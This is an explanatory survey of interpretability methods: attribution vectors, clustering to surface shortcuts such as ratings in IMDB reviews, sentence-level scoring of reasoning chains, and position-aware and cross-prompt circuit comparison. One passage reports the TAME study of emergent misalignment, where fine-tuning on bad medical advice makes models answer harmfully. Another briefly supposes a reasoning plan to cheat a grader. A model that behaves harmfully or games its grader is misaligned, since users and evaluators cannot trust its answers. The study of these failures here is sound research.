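| Scores in order | dull 1, plot 1, "3" 6, "/" 2, "10" 3 | left 0.5, "10" 1, minutes 0.5, "3" 8, "/" 1, "10" 4 |
| Largest score per item | no change | "10" keeps 4 and loses 1 |
| Top 3: ("3", "/", "10") | (6, 2, 3) | (8, 1, 4) |
| Scaled to length 1 | (0.86, 0.29, 0.43) | (0.89, 0.11, 0.44) |

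The cosine similarity is (6·8 + 2·1 + 3·4) / (7·9) = 62/63, so the cosine distance between the two reviews is about 0.02. If we padded the shorter list of scores with zeros and compared the lists position by position, the distance would be 0.88.

A second version multiplies the vector by the model's table of word embeddings, E, before scaling:

r_emb = r · E.

Each row of E is a short vector for one vocabulary item, and items that the model treats alike tend to have similar rows. With toy embeddings of (1, 0) for "3", (0, 1) for "/" and (1, 1) for "10", the first review becomes 6·(1, 0) + 2·(0, 1) + 3·(1, 1) = (9, 5). Suppose a third review has the same scores but a rating of 4/10. In the vocabulary version, it shares only "/" and "10" with the first review, and the distance between them is 0.73. If "4" has the embedding (0.9, 0.1), the third review becomes (8.4, 5.6), and its distance from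 the first is less than 0.01.

### Planted rules and film ratings

Ebert and colleagues first tested the method on a shortcut they had planted. They inserted artificial words into short film-review sentences. COMMON together with CLASS_0 always made the label 0, and COMMON with CLASS_1 always made it 1. None of these words had any effect alone. The trained model followed the rule in every synthetic test sentence. Of the test sentences it labelled 0, 227 contained the planted pair. The researchers used k-means to divide all the sentences labelled 0 into three clusters and looked for a cluster containing the 227.

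The second test used 2,500 IMDB film reviews that a model had labelled negative. Of these, 245 contained a numeric rating such as "4/10", which reveals the label by itself. The researchers used five clusters.

They compared their vectors with three baselines. The first weights each word by its statistical association with the predicted class (PMI), the second averages the embeddings of all tokens, and the third is BERT's summary vector from its last layer. For each method, the table shows the cluster with the highest precision, which is the share of its texts that contain the pattern. Recall is the share of all texts with the pattern that are in the cluster.

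| Vector | Planted pair: precision | Planted pair: recall | Ratings: precision | Ratings: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMI | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| Average embedding | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| BERT summary vector | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.58 |
| Vocabulary vector, Grad-L2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Embedding version, Grad-L2 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| Vocabulary vector, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
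| Embedding version, Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

The planted pair is weak evidence for the value of attributions, because clustering on BERT's summary vector also found it perfectly. The film ratings are more informative. About 10% of the 2,500 reviews contained a rating, so a precision of 0.12 to 0.16 is barely better than selecting reviews at random. The best cluster for the summary vector contained almost half of all reviews. The PMI vector failed because a token like "3" occurs in both positive and negative reviews.

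Choosing the most precise cluster requires knowing which reviews contain a rating. An analyst who doesn't know the shortcut would have to notice it in the cluster's top terms, which here were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". That is easy to spot, but the experiment rediscovered a shortcut that other researchers had already found by reading reviews.

The number of clusters hardly affected the vocabulary vector. With 20 clusters, its precision was still 0.98 and its recall 0.47. The embedding version was less stable, with precision falling to 0.81 and recall to 0.22.

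### Why half the ratings were missing

Most of the missing reviews had at most one digit among their five highest-scoring tokens, and they ended up scattered across the other clusters. This happened mainly because the attribution method gave the ratings in these reviews low scores. The cut at five tokens mattered little, since keeping the whole vocabulary only raised recall from 0.50 to 0.52.

Some of those low scores may be correct. The researchers counted ratings with text-search patterns, which show that a rating was present but not that the model used it. In a long review full of words like "terrible" and "boring", the model may hardly have needed the rating. So a recall of 0.50 does not mean the method missed half the decisions based on ratings.

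The attribution method made an even larger difference. Replacing Grad-L2 with Integrated Gradients lowered precision on the ratings from 0.98 to 0.13. Bastings and colleagues had seen similar differences when they planted three kinds of shortcuts in three datasets and measured how many of the planted tokens each method ranked at the top. For BERT, Grad-L2 scored at least 0.99 out of 1 in seven of the nine combinations. Averaging the components of the gradient instead of taking its length gave only 0.34 to 0.46. One reason may be that positive and negative components cancel out. For example, the average of (3, −4) is −0.5, although its length is 5.

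Integrated Gradients' score depended strongly on its reference input. For a single planted token in IMDB reviews, it scored 0.99 with a reference made of BERT's mask token, 0.59 with zeros, and 0.28 with the padding token. The best method also changed with the model. On LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time, Grad-L2 scored only about 0.5 in six of the nine combinations.

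Newer methods can move the scores to different tokens. Eshuijs and colleagues developed one for GPT-2, a model that processes text from left to right. In "4/10" it gives "10" a higher score than "4", because the meaning of the rating only becomes clear at the "10". In a vocabulary vector, this could make "4/10" and "9/10" look more alike.

Ebert and colleagues also tested whether high-scoring words changed the output. They averaged the vocabulary vectors of all toxic comments in a Wikipedia training set and took the ten tokens with the highest averages. Inserting one of these into a harmless comment raised the model's probability of "toxic" by 0.41 on average. The ten tokens with the highest PMI raised it by 0.31, and a published list of identity terms such as "gay" and "muslim" raised it by 0.06. Masking tokens from these three lists in toxic comments lowered the probability by 0.34, 0.22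 and 0.12 respectively.

The vectors also helped explain individual errors. The model labelled "dogs pee more than they poo" toxic, and the sentence's nearest neighbours in the training data included insults containing "pee". The researchers found plausible explanations for 22 of 28 puzzling errors with the vocabulary vector and for 20 with PMI, a difference they think may not be significant.

### Word order, negation and synonyms

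A vocabulary vector doesn't record token order. In one experiment by Bastings and colleagues, two artificial tokens meant label 0 in one order and label 1 in the other. If the tokens get the same scores in both orders, the two vectors are identical. The same is true of "good, not bad" and "bad, not good". Clustering each predicted class separately, as Ebert and colleagues did, would usually put these two phrases in different clusters. But if "not" and "good" both score highly in a negative review, the vector doesn't show whether the model read them as "not good" or found them in different sentences.

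Shortcuts based on the length of a text, or on which part of it the model uses, are also invisible. For example, a model that compares two sentences may ignore the first and judge only the second, which is the textual equivalent of the aeroplane padding.

Synonyms cause the opposite problem, splitting one strategy into several clusters. Apart from the rating cluster, the IMDB experiment produced four clusters with these top terms:

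- terrible, horrible, boring, recommend, dull (71% of reviews)
- worst, terrible, avoid, bad, horrible (8%)
- bad, horrible, acting, worst, recommend (8%)
- awful, worst, avoid, bad, terrible (6%)

In all four, the model seems to have relied on words of strong dislike, and they differ mainly in which word came first. The embedding version is meant to group such words together, but on the ratings it gained only 0.03 in recall and lost 0.05 in precision. One coordinate can also combine different meanings, such as the "10" in "10 minutes" and the "10" in "3/10".

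When texts share a template, matching tokens by role can keep some of the token order. This does not work for free text such as reviews, which has no common template.

### Larger collections since 2025

Recent studies often skip clustering and average each word's scores over a whole dataset. Ghosh did this for two classifiers that detect bias in news sentences, using the mean absolute SHAP score of each word. SHAP measures how much the output changes on average when a word is added to different subsets of the other words. The top words for both models included "dubious" and "antisemitic". Such a list is easy to read, but it doesn't show which words the model used together, and a rare word can reach the top with a single high score.

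Ghosh also compared the size of the scores for correct and wrong predictions. One model had higher scores when it wrongly labeled a sentence as biased than when it was right. The other showed the opposite pattern and produced 63% fewer false positives. The comparison included only 37 false positives from the first model and 12 from the second.

Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, used a much larger collection of 409,330 tokens from 6,849 answers containing bad medical advice. Training a language model on such answers can make it behave harmfully on unrelated questions, which is known as emergent misalignment. *TAME* scores tokens to measure the effect of training instead of to explain a single decision. A token's score is the increase in its log-probability after training, so a token that went from −3 to −1 scores 2.

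They then sorted the tokens into four groups, including medical terms and words that express unwarranted certainty, such as "completely" and "safe". In a Llama model, the certainty words made up 5.3% of the tokens but 12.9% of the total score among the top 1%. Medical terms made up 2.9% of the tokens and only 0.44% of that score.

This difference could arise simply because the probabilities of rare words have more room to rise. Masud and Parvez therefore compared only tokens that had been about equally predictable before training. Certainty words were still overrepresented among the highest scores, by a median factor of 1.86 in Llama but only 1.10 in a Qwen model. They also subtracted each answer's average score, in case some answers had become more likely as a whole. This lowered the factors to 1.49 for Llama and 0.77 for Qwen. A ranking of words across a corpus can thus depend on rarity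 as much as on meaning.

Finally, they trained new, smaller models that did not learn from the highest-scoring 40% of tokens. The share of harmful answers fell from 8.6% to 0.4% for Llama and from 4.5% to 0.1% for Qwen. Leaving out a random 40% instead gave 8.0% for Llama and 6.4% for Qwen. The high-scoring tokens were also harder to predict, so leaving them out removed more of the training signal than leaving out random tokens did. Each result comes from a single training run.

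### Sentences as units for long reasoning

The chain of thought that a reasoning model writes before it answers is too long to analyse word by word. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 solutions to difficult maths problems. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. They used sentences as their units because a sentence is more coherent than a token and less likely than a paragraph to mix several steps.

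To score a sentence, they let the model finish its reasoning 100 times from just after that sentence and 100 times from just before it. From the second set, they used the cases in which the model wrote something different in that place. The score is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions of final answers:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) · ln(p(a) / q(a)),

where p is the distribution without the sentence and q the distribution with it. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time without the sentence and 90% with it, and there is only one wrong answer, the score is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.1) ≈ 0.75. If the sentence makes no difference, the score is 0.

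The researchers also had a language model label each sentence with one of eight functions, such as planning, recalling a fact, calculating or checking. Averaging the scores for each function could describe a chain of any length with the same eight coordinates. On average, planning sentences and expressions of uncertainty had higher scores than calculations, but calculations scored highest when the researchers interrupted the model after each sentence and forced it to answer. The labels also omit the content of a plan, so a plan to solve a problem and a plan to cheat the grader would both count as planning.

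A deleted sentence may come back later in other words, so *Thought Branches* (2025) measures a sentence's importance only in continuations where nothing similar reappears. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (2026) uses segments instead of sentences, starting a new one at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) let the user define the units. They remove one unit at a time and measure how the log-probability of each later unit changes. To make units of different lengths comparable, they average the change over tokens. If every token's log-probability falls by 0.2, the total falls by 1 for a 5-token unit and by 10 for a 50-token unit, but the average falls by 0.2 for both. The resulting table of influences grows with the number of units, so they compare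 models and datasets using summary measures calculated from it.

Position also affects these scores. In *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026), the total size of the attributions declined gradually over the generated text but was still more than half its peak at position 31. Nearby sentences tend to influence each other more than distant ones. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) corrects for this by dividing each effect by the average effect between sentences the same distance apart, and counts a pair as dependent only if the result is at least 8.

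Attributing generated text also requires deciding whether the model's own earlier words can receive credit. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a summary containing an invented fact. If the scores credit earlier words of the summary rather than the source document, the document may still have played a part, because those words may depend on it.

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, pass the credit given to earlier generated sentences back to the prompt. Suppose a model's first sentence depends entirely on prompt sentence A, and its second depends 80% on its first sentence and 20% on prompt sentence B. Direct attribution of the second sentence credits only B, while their method gives 80% to A and 20% to B. They set negative scores to zero, which removes evidence against an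 output, and scale each sentence's incoming scores to sum to 1, which removes the overall strength of the influence.

One can also compare the sentences themselves across many chains. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) averages a model's activations, rather than attributions, over each sentence, which gives a vector of 2,880 numbers regardless of the sentence's length. The study collected 153,622 such vectors and clustered a sample of 25,000 with k-means. To find clusters typical of the moment when the model committed to an action, the researchers compared each commitment sentence with another sentence from the same decision, matched by position. Without the matching, a cluster could stand out merely because its sentences tend to come late in the reasoning.

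## Matching positions and circuits across different prompts

Word and sentence scores show which parts of a text mattered, while circuits describe what the model did with them. A language model consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between token positions, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. The model's computation graph has these components as nodes and an edge wherever the output of one feeds into another. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) defines a circuit as a minimal subgraph of this graph that carries out a specific task. Researchers usually find a circuit by scoring every edge and keeping those with the largest effect on the output.

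### Why two prompts give different graphs

Heads and MLP blocks do many unrelated jobs, so Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use smaller units. They replace the MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to predict the blocks' outputs. Its latents, or features, become the nodes of an attribution graph. The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, for the possible next tokens, and for the part of each MLP output that the transcoder fails to reproduce. An edge from a feature s to a feature t has the weight

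A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s and w(s→t) is its effect on t per unit of activation.

One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completed with "DAG". The graph contains a path from each of the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through features that promote its first letter. It doesn't show why the model attended to these words, because the method takes the attention patterns as given.

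Each attribution graph belongs to one prompt, and its size depends on the prompt's length. Roughly a hundred features are active at each token position, so a 10-token prompt has about 1,000 feature nodes and a 45-token prompt about 4,500. Even short prompts can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graphs, which typically removes 90% of the nodes and loses 20% of the explained behaviour. Pruned graphs from two prompts differ in both their positions and their nodes, since each prompt activates different features.

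### Two errors from summing over positions

The simplest way to remove the positions is to add up each edge's scores over all of them. Many automatic methods do this, including edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP runs the model on a prompt x and on an altered version of it, and estimates the importance of the edge from u to v as

g(e) ≈ (z*ᵤ − zᵤ)ᵀ ∇ᵥM(x).

zᵤ and z*ᵤ are the outputs of u on the original and the altered prompt. M measures the behaviour, for example how much higher the model scores the right answer than a wrong one. The gradient ∇ᵥM(x) is the sensitivity of M to the input of v. If the output of u changes by (1, 2) and the gradient is (3, −1), the edge's score is 1·3 + 2·(−1) = 1.

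Suppose three edges have these scores in a four-token prompt:

| Edge | Scores by position | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, −8, 0, 0 | 1 | 17 | 9 |
| B | 6, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 |

Edge A has the two strongest effects in the table, but it ranks last by plain sum because those effects have opposite signs. Haklay and colleagues call this cancellation. Edge C ranks first even though its effect is small at every position, which they call overestimation. Taking absolute values before summing prevents the cancellation in A but still leaves C ahead of B. Overestimation also grows with prompt length. An edge that scores 2 at every position totals 80 in a 40-token prompt.

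The researchers measured both errors in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, the model must complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They ranked all edges twice, once taking absolute values before summing over positions and once after. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed by 17.1%. As a control, they applied the same ranking method to different subsets of the data, which gave lists that differed by 3.9%. For overestimation, they compared the sum of absolute values with the largest absolute value. The top lists differed by 17.5%, against 3.6% for the control. For the top 10% of edges, the differences fell to about 12%.

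These comparisons show that the pooling rule changes the circuit. To find out which circuit is better, Haklay and colleagues also tested how well the circuits reproduce the model's behaviour.

### Schemas

Their method, position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP), scores each edge separately at every position. It also scores the edges that carry information from an earlier position to an attention head at a later one. This is enough for prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17", where the model must continue with a later year. All prompts in this dataset, Greater-Than, have the same number of tokens in the same roles, so the researchers can average the scores position by position.

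For prompts of different lengths they use a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans. "War" in one prompt and "Black Plague" in another both get the label "Subject". The schema defines an abstract graph with one position per span. Each abstract edge e stands for a set fₓ(e) of edges in the real graph of prompt x, and its score is

g_S(e) = (1/|D|) Σₓ Σ gₓ(e′),

where the inner sum runs over the edges e′ in fₓ(e) and the outer sum over all prompts x in the dataset D. If an edge from the subject to the last token scores 6 for "war", and the matching edges score 1 for "Black" and 3 for "Plague", the abstract edge gets (6 + 4)/2 = 5.

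Within a span, opposite scores can still cancel, as 5 and −5 for "Black" and "Plague" would, and many small scores in a long span can add up to a large total. Even an attention edge between a 3-token span and a 4-token span combines 12 edges between individual tokens. Important tokens should therefore have their own spans.

The inner sum alone gives one vector per prompt, with the same coordinates for every prompt that fits the schema. An analyst could cluster these vectors the way SpRAy clusters heatmaps. Haklay and colleagues average them instead, which assumes that the model handles all the prompts the same way.

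To test a circuit, they disabled every edge outside it and counted how often the circuit alone predicted the same token as the full model. They used 500 prompts to find each circuit and 500 others to test it. On Greater-Than, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones despite having orders of magnitude fewer edges. Position-aware circuits also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on IOI and on Winobias, a test of gender stereotypes. They are smaller partly because they can include an edge at only some positions, while an ordinary circuit must include it at every position or none.

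Winobias is the closest of these tasks to a search for shortcuts. In "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", "she" refers to the doctor, but the stereotyped answer is the nurse. Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped answer on 64.8% of prompts of this kind. The researchers built the circuit only from prompts with a stereotyped answer, so they already knew which shortcut to look for.

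Writing a schema by hand takes work, so a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also wrote one. It drafted three schemas from different groups of five prompts, merged the drafts, and assigned each prompt's tokens to the resulting spans. In one version, it also received a mask marking the tokens the studied model was most sensitive to.

On Greater-Than, the mask led Claude to separate the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human-written schema did, instead of putting all four in one span. The small circuits also became more faithful. Overall, circuits based on masked schemas were as faithful as those based on human-written ones, and sometimes more so.

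Schemas still require the same spans in the same order. "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" have the same answer, but the two names swap places. Haklay and colleagues had to write two schemas and analyse the two kinds of prompt separately. A single schema would have to put both names into one span, which would mix up the tokens the model must distinguish.

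### Matching features by identity

Free text has no common set of spans, but transcoder features can provide coordinates. If every graph uses the same dictionary, feature 500 is the same entry in all of them. Dropping each feature's position gives a vector with one coordinate per feature, much like the vocabulary vector, which has one per token. This assumes the features are stable enough to serve as nodes.

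Merging positions can also make scores cancel. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in image-generating models, merges all of a feature's positions by adding their signed scores, but only after building the graph. If it merged them first, a source whose contributions cancel would never enter the graph.

Comparing nodes exactly can also exaggerate differences. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) changed a single fact in a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, for example so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then compared the attribution graphs of the same prompt before and after the edit. Across 500 edits, 94.4% of the nodes counted as newly appeared. They also measured how much activations changed on prompts about other facts, which the edit should not have affected. Keeping only the nodes whose change exceeded nearly all of those changes left 14.0%.

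Friedman and Song can keep the positions in this comparison because the prompt stays the same. They have also released a tool that pools a feature's score across different wordings of the same fact, but have not evaluated it.

Some features recur across prompts. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces which features contribute to a model's internal representation of a concept, such as toxicity or sentiment. Across the graphs for 100 prompts, the features that best predicted the concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, while the outer parts of the graphs varied from prompt to prompt. Recurrence was strongest for toxicity and sentiment, where a few features tied to specific words contributed much of the representation, and weaker for reasoning.

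### Grouping features by behaviour

Matching by identity fails when the model uses different features for the same job on two prompts. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, group features by how they respond to four or five extra prompts on related concepts. In the graph for "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one feature was most active on "is", so it looked like a detector for that word. On the extra prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", but always just before the word "capital". The method therefore labels it "Say (capital)", meaning that it promotes "capital" as the next word.

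Fixed rules assign each feature one of four roles, such as detecting a particular word or promoting one. Features with the same role and name form a group. The method put 458 of the Dallas graph's 1,182 features into eight groups, including "Texas", "Austin" and "Say (Austin)". A human annotation of the same graph has 21 features in five groups.

Birardi and Paulo tested the groups by weakening the features for one state and strengthening those for another. With Texas as the target, this changed the answer to Austin for 40 of the 49 other states. Using the human labels for the Dallas graph gave 38, and random features gave none. Swaps between any two of the 50 states succeeded 72.8% of the time, against 0.7% for random features. These rates come from a search over several combinations of groups and several strengths for each pair. With the default settings, only 31.4% of the swaps worked.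 For paintings and their painters, only 18.9% worked even after the search.

The names of the groups are not yet shared coordinates. Birardi and Paulo compared the Dallas graph with one for Oakland, where the answer is Sacramento:

| Features | Number |
|---|---|
| In both graphs, in groups with the same name | 119 |
| In both graphs, in groups with different names | 29 |
| Only in the Dallas graph | 55 |
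| Only in the Oakland graph | 62 |

Of the 29 features with different group names, 15 moved from "Say (Austin)" to "Say (Sacramento)". A comparison by name would count them as different, although they do the same job in both graphs. Replacing the names with general roles (city, state, capital) would solve this, but someone would have to define those roles for each kind of question, as they would for a schema.

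When features are matched by identity, the two graphs share 148 of the 265 features that appear in either one, a Jaccard similarity of 0.56. This pair is unusually similar. The average was 0.47 for pairs of states and between 0.29 and 0.36 in the other three subject areas. The overlap between states fell from 0.54 in the early layers to 0.29 in the late ones, where the model prepares its specific answer.

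*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares features within each prompt, then averages the results across prompts. It describes each feature in a prompt by two lists: how much each input token contributed to it, and how much it contributed to each likely next token. The first list has one entry per input token, so its length varies between prompts, but two features in the same prompt always have lists of equal length. *ADAG* can therefore calculate the cosine similarity of their lists without padding or stretching them, and it averages this similarity over the prompts where both features occur. For example, if the similarity is 1 in a 3-token prompt and 0.7 in a 5-token prompt, the average is 0.85.

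Within a prompt, the researchers set negative similarities to zero, then combine the similarity a of the input lists and the similarity b of the output lists as 2ab/(a + b). Two features that respond to the same words but have opposite effects on the output therefore have a combined similarity of 0. The researchers then apply spectral clustering to the averaged similarities. On questions about state capitals with 16 clusters, 0.1% of the pairs within a cluster had opposite effects on all the outputs, compared with 14.4% when they instead joined the lists from all prompts into one long vector and used k-means.

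Summing the attributions in each cluster would give every prompt a short vector of the same length. However, two features that never occur in the same prompt have a similarity of 0. Features for "dreadful" and "awful" could serve the same function in different reviews, but they would share a cluster only if other features were similar to both.

### Comparing only the structure

An even coarser map ignores which features a graph contains and describes only how its nodes are connected. One version counts motifs, small patterns of connections such as the feedforward loop, in which A affects C both directly and through B. Larger graphs contain more of almost every pattern, so the count is compared with counts from random graphs in which every node keeps its number of incoming and outgoing edges. If a graph has 30 feedforward loops and its random versions have 10 on average, with a standard deviation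 of 4, the score is (30 − 10)/4 = 5.

Three nodes can form 16 patterns, so every graph becomes a vector of 16 scores. In 99 attribution graphs from the website Neuronpedia, these scores still depended on graph size. The score for feedforward loops correlated at 0.86 with the number of edges, and scaling each vector to length 1 reduced this correlation to −0.02.

The scaled vectors were very similar. In all 99 cases, feedforward loops were more common than in the random graphs. The average vectors for different kinds of task, such as arithmetic, code and factual recall, had cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.998. Even the graphs for the Dallas question and for a refusal to explain how to make a bomb had the same main pattern. Motif counts can flag an unusual graph, but they seem too coarse to distinguish between strategies.

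In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) build an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning, then summarise the graph's structure and some information about its features in a fixed-length vector. The vector includes the number of active features, their average activation and influence, their distribution across layers, and the density of the connections. A classifier uses the vector to predict whether the step is wrong.

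The researchers report the AUROC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random wrong step above a random correct one. Guessing gives 50%.

| Task | Graph vector | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| Logical expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% |
| School maths problems | 70.2% | 62.6% |

Only 1.2% of the arithmetic steps were wrong, which makes the result less useful in practice than it looks. At the setting that catches 95% of the errors, the classifier also flags 37% of the correct steps. In 1,000 steps, it would therefore catch about 11 of the 12 errors and raise about 366 false alarms.

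The vectors have the same coordinates for every task, but errors look different from task to task. A classifier trained on arithmetic reached only 57.0% on the school problems, and one trained on the school problems did slightly worse than guessing on logical expressions. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the performance. Removing the statistics on feature activation and influence lowered the arithmetic result to 88.3%, more than removing the measures of connection patterns, which lowered it to 90.9%.

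The vector alone can't show what caused an error. In one case, the model multiplied too early when it evaluated 7·((5 + 9) + 7), and the classifier flagged the step. To find the cause, the researchers had to go back to the full graph, which contained a highly active feature associated with multiplication. When they set that feature to zero, the model added first and got the right answer.

### Keeping only what recurs

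Instead of comparing whole graphs, one can keep the parts that appear in most of them. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, find a circuit Cᵢ for each prompt and define the consensus circuit as

S_P = all units that appear in at least a share P of the circuits Cᵢ.

Suppose four prompts have the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, e} and {a, c, f}. The consensus circuit is {a, b, c} at P = 50% and {a} at P = 100%. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the consensus. At P = 50%, reuse is (3/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 2/3)/4 = 75%.

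A consensus circuit is a poor tool for finding rare shortcuts. If a model used the source tag on one horse picture in five, the units involved would appear in 20% of the circuits, and a threshold of 50% would remove them. It is safer to cluster the circuits first and form a consensus within each cluster.

*CIRCUS* (Parekh, 2026) applies the same idea to a single prompt. It prunes one attribution graph with several settings and keeps the edges that survive all of them. If each setting were only a stricter version of the last, the consensus would be the same as the strictest graph, so the nine settings used on Gemma-2-2B were chosen to remove different parts of the graph. Pairs of the pruned graphs had an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.33, so the pruning settings are among the things to fix before comparing prompts.

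### One task, several circuits

Averaging over prompts makes sense only if the model uses one circuit for the whole task. Franco, Tassis and colleagues (2026) tested this on IOI in *Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. They wrote 3,000 prompts with 15 different wordings, each with the two names in both orders, and traced a separate circuit for every prompt that a model answered correctly.

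The researchers represented each circuit as a set of edges and the signals they carry, where a signal is a particular direction in the model's internal vectors. If two prompts use the same edge between two heads but the edge carries different signals, it counts as a match only when no signals are included in the sets. The researchers measured the distance between two sets as 1 minus their Jaccard similarity, then repeatedly merged the two groups of prompts with the smallest average distance between them. Sets that included signals gave clearer clusters than sets of only edges or only heads and MLP blocks.

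None of the three models had a single circuit for the task, and the clusters differed from model to model:

- GPT-2 small had two clearly separate families of circuits, one for each order of the names.
- Pythia-160M, a model of similar size and design, grouped the prompts mainly by wording, with little sign of a split by name order.
- Gemma-2-2B showed some tendency to separate the two orders, but several clusters cut across both order and wording.

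The two schemas that Haklay and colleagues had to write for practical reasons therefore match a real difference within GPT-2 small. In Pythia-160M, however, averaging all the wordings with the same name order would still mix several circuits.

Franco and colleagues summarise each cluster by the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. This representative is the circuit of a real prompt, whereas an average can contain a combination of edges found in no prompt's circuit. When they compared the representatives, some signals were the same in several families, while in other places different heads played similar roles. Two clusters can therefore reflect one strategy carried out by different parts of the model, much as the film reviews split into clusters for "terrible" and "awful".

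A later version of the study, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, adds a comparison of four languages. The model reused many components across languages, but the signals were often specific to one language. A map that records only components would not show this difference.

### Consistent or specific

Li and Subramani tested both sides of this trade-off on five models, with 1,000 prompts for each of six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions. They built circuits from the top 10% of units, where a unit was either a whole component (a head or an MLP block) or a single MLP neuron. A good circuit should be consistent, with mostly the same units for every prompt in a task. It should also be specific, so that disabling it hurts performance on its own task more than on others. These criteria match the two demands on a map φ, which should place similar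 cases close together and different ones far apart.

| Unit | Median reuse within a task (P = 50%) | Extra loss of accuracy on the circuit's own task |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 points |

The last column compares disabling a task's own circuit with disabling the circuits of the other five tasks. For circuits made of whole components, the two had almost the same effect. The component circuits of two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Two prompts with similar component circuits may therefore share little beyond the components that the model needs for almost every task.

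In a smaller test on Gemma-2-2B, using SAE latents instead of neurons did not solve the problem. The resulting circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

Reuse can be low even when many prompts share a circuit. If a task had five equally common circuits with no neurons in common, no neuron would reach the 50% threshold, and reuse would be zero. Li and Subramani did not cluster the circuits within a task, so we can't tell from their figures whether the prompts fall into groups like these or their circuits vary without any pattern.

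Li and Subramani also repeated the analysis with a second attribution method, based on LRP. The general contrast between components and neurons remained, but the circuits changed. For the same task, the component circuits from the two methods had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between circuits for different tasks under the first method.

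## Describing image decisions by the concepts they use

A circuit follows a decision through the whole network. A simpler option for images is to record how much each part of a single layer contributed to the output. In a convolutional network, a common design for image models, these parts are channels. Each channel applies the same small filter at every position, so a channel that responds to fur does so wherever the fur is. The chann­els' contributions give some idea of what the evidence was, rather than its location, which a pixel heatmap shows.

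### Summing each channel over all positions

Besides scoring the pixels, LRP gives each channel i in a layer a relevance Rᵢ(u, v) at each position (u, v). Adding these up over all positions gives one number per channel:

νᵢ = Σᵤ Σᵥ Rᵢ(u, v)

The result ν is a concept vector, a list of scores that say how much the decision used each concept. Its length depends only on the number of channels. Here is an invented example with two channels and a 2×2 grid, where a slash separates the rows:

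| Image | Fur channel | Eye channel | ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on the left | 3, 0 / 1, 0 | 2, 0 / 0, 0 | (4, 2) |
| Dog on the right | 0, 3 / 0, 1 | 0, 2 / 0, 0 | (4, 2) |
| Larger dog | 1, 1 / 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 / 0.5, 0.5 | (4, 2) |

The first two images have identical concept vectors, but comparing them position by position would give a cosine distance of 1. Max pooling would also be unaffected by the move, but it would give (3, 2) for the small dog and (1, 0.5) for the larger one. In a real network, the concept vectors would match only approximately, because moving an object changes how it lines up with the layer's coarse grid.

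The two sums still add up to the output, 6. A single sum over the whole heatmap would lose how this total divides among the channels.

A channel number such as 274 means nothing to a reader, so Achtibat and colleagues developed concept relevance propagation (CRP) to link channels back to pictures. CRP runs LRP back to the chosen layer, sets the relevance of every channel except one to zero, and then continues to the pixels. For a channel c, the LRP rule becomes

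Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₕ zₕⱼ) · δ(j, c) · Rⱼ,

where δ(j, c) is 1 if neuron j belongs to channel c and 0 otherwise. For the dog on the left, the fur channel passes on 4 of the 6 units of relevance, so the "fur" heatmap adds up to 4.

To find out what a channel represents, the researchers look at the pictures in which it had the highest relevance. Choosing pictures by activation can give a different impression. For example, several channels responded to a watermark on a picture from the ImageNet class "safe". The pictures that activated these channels most suggested that they responded to white strokes in general, but the pictures in which they had the highest relevance showed that the model mainly used them for written characters.

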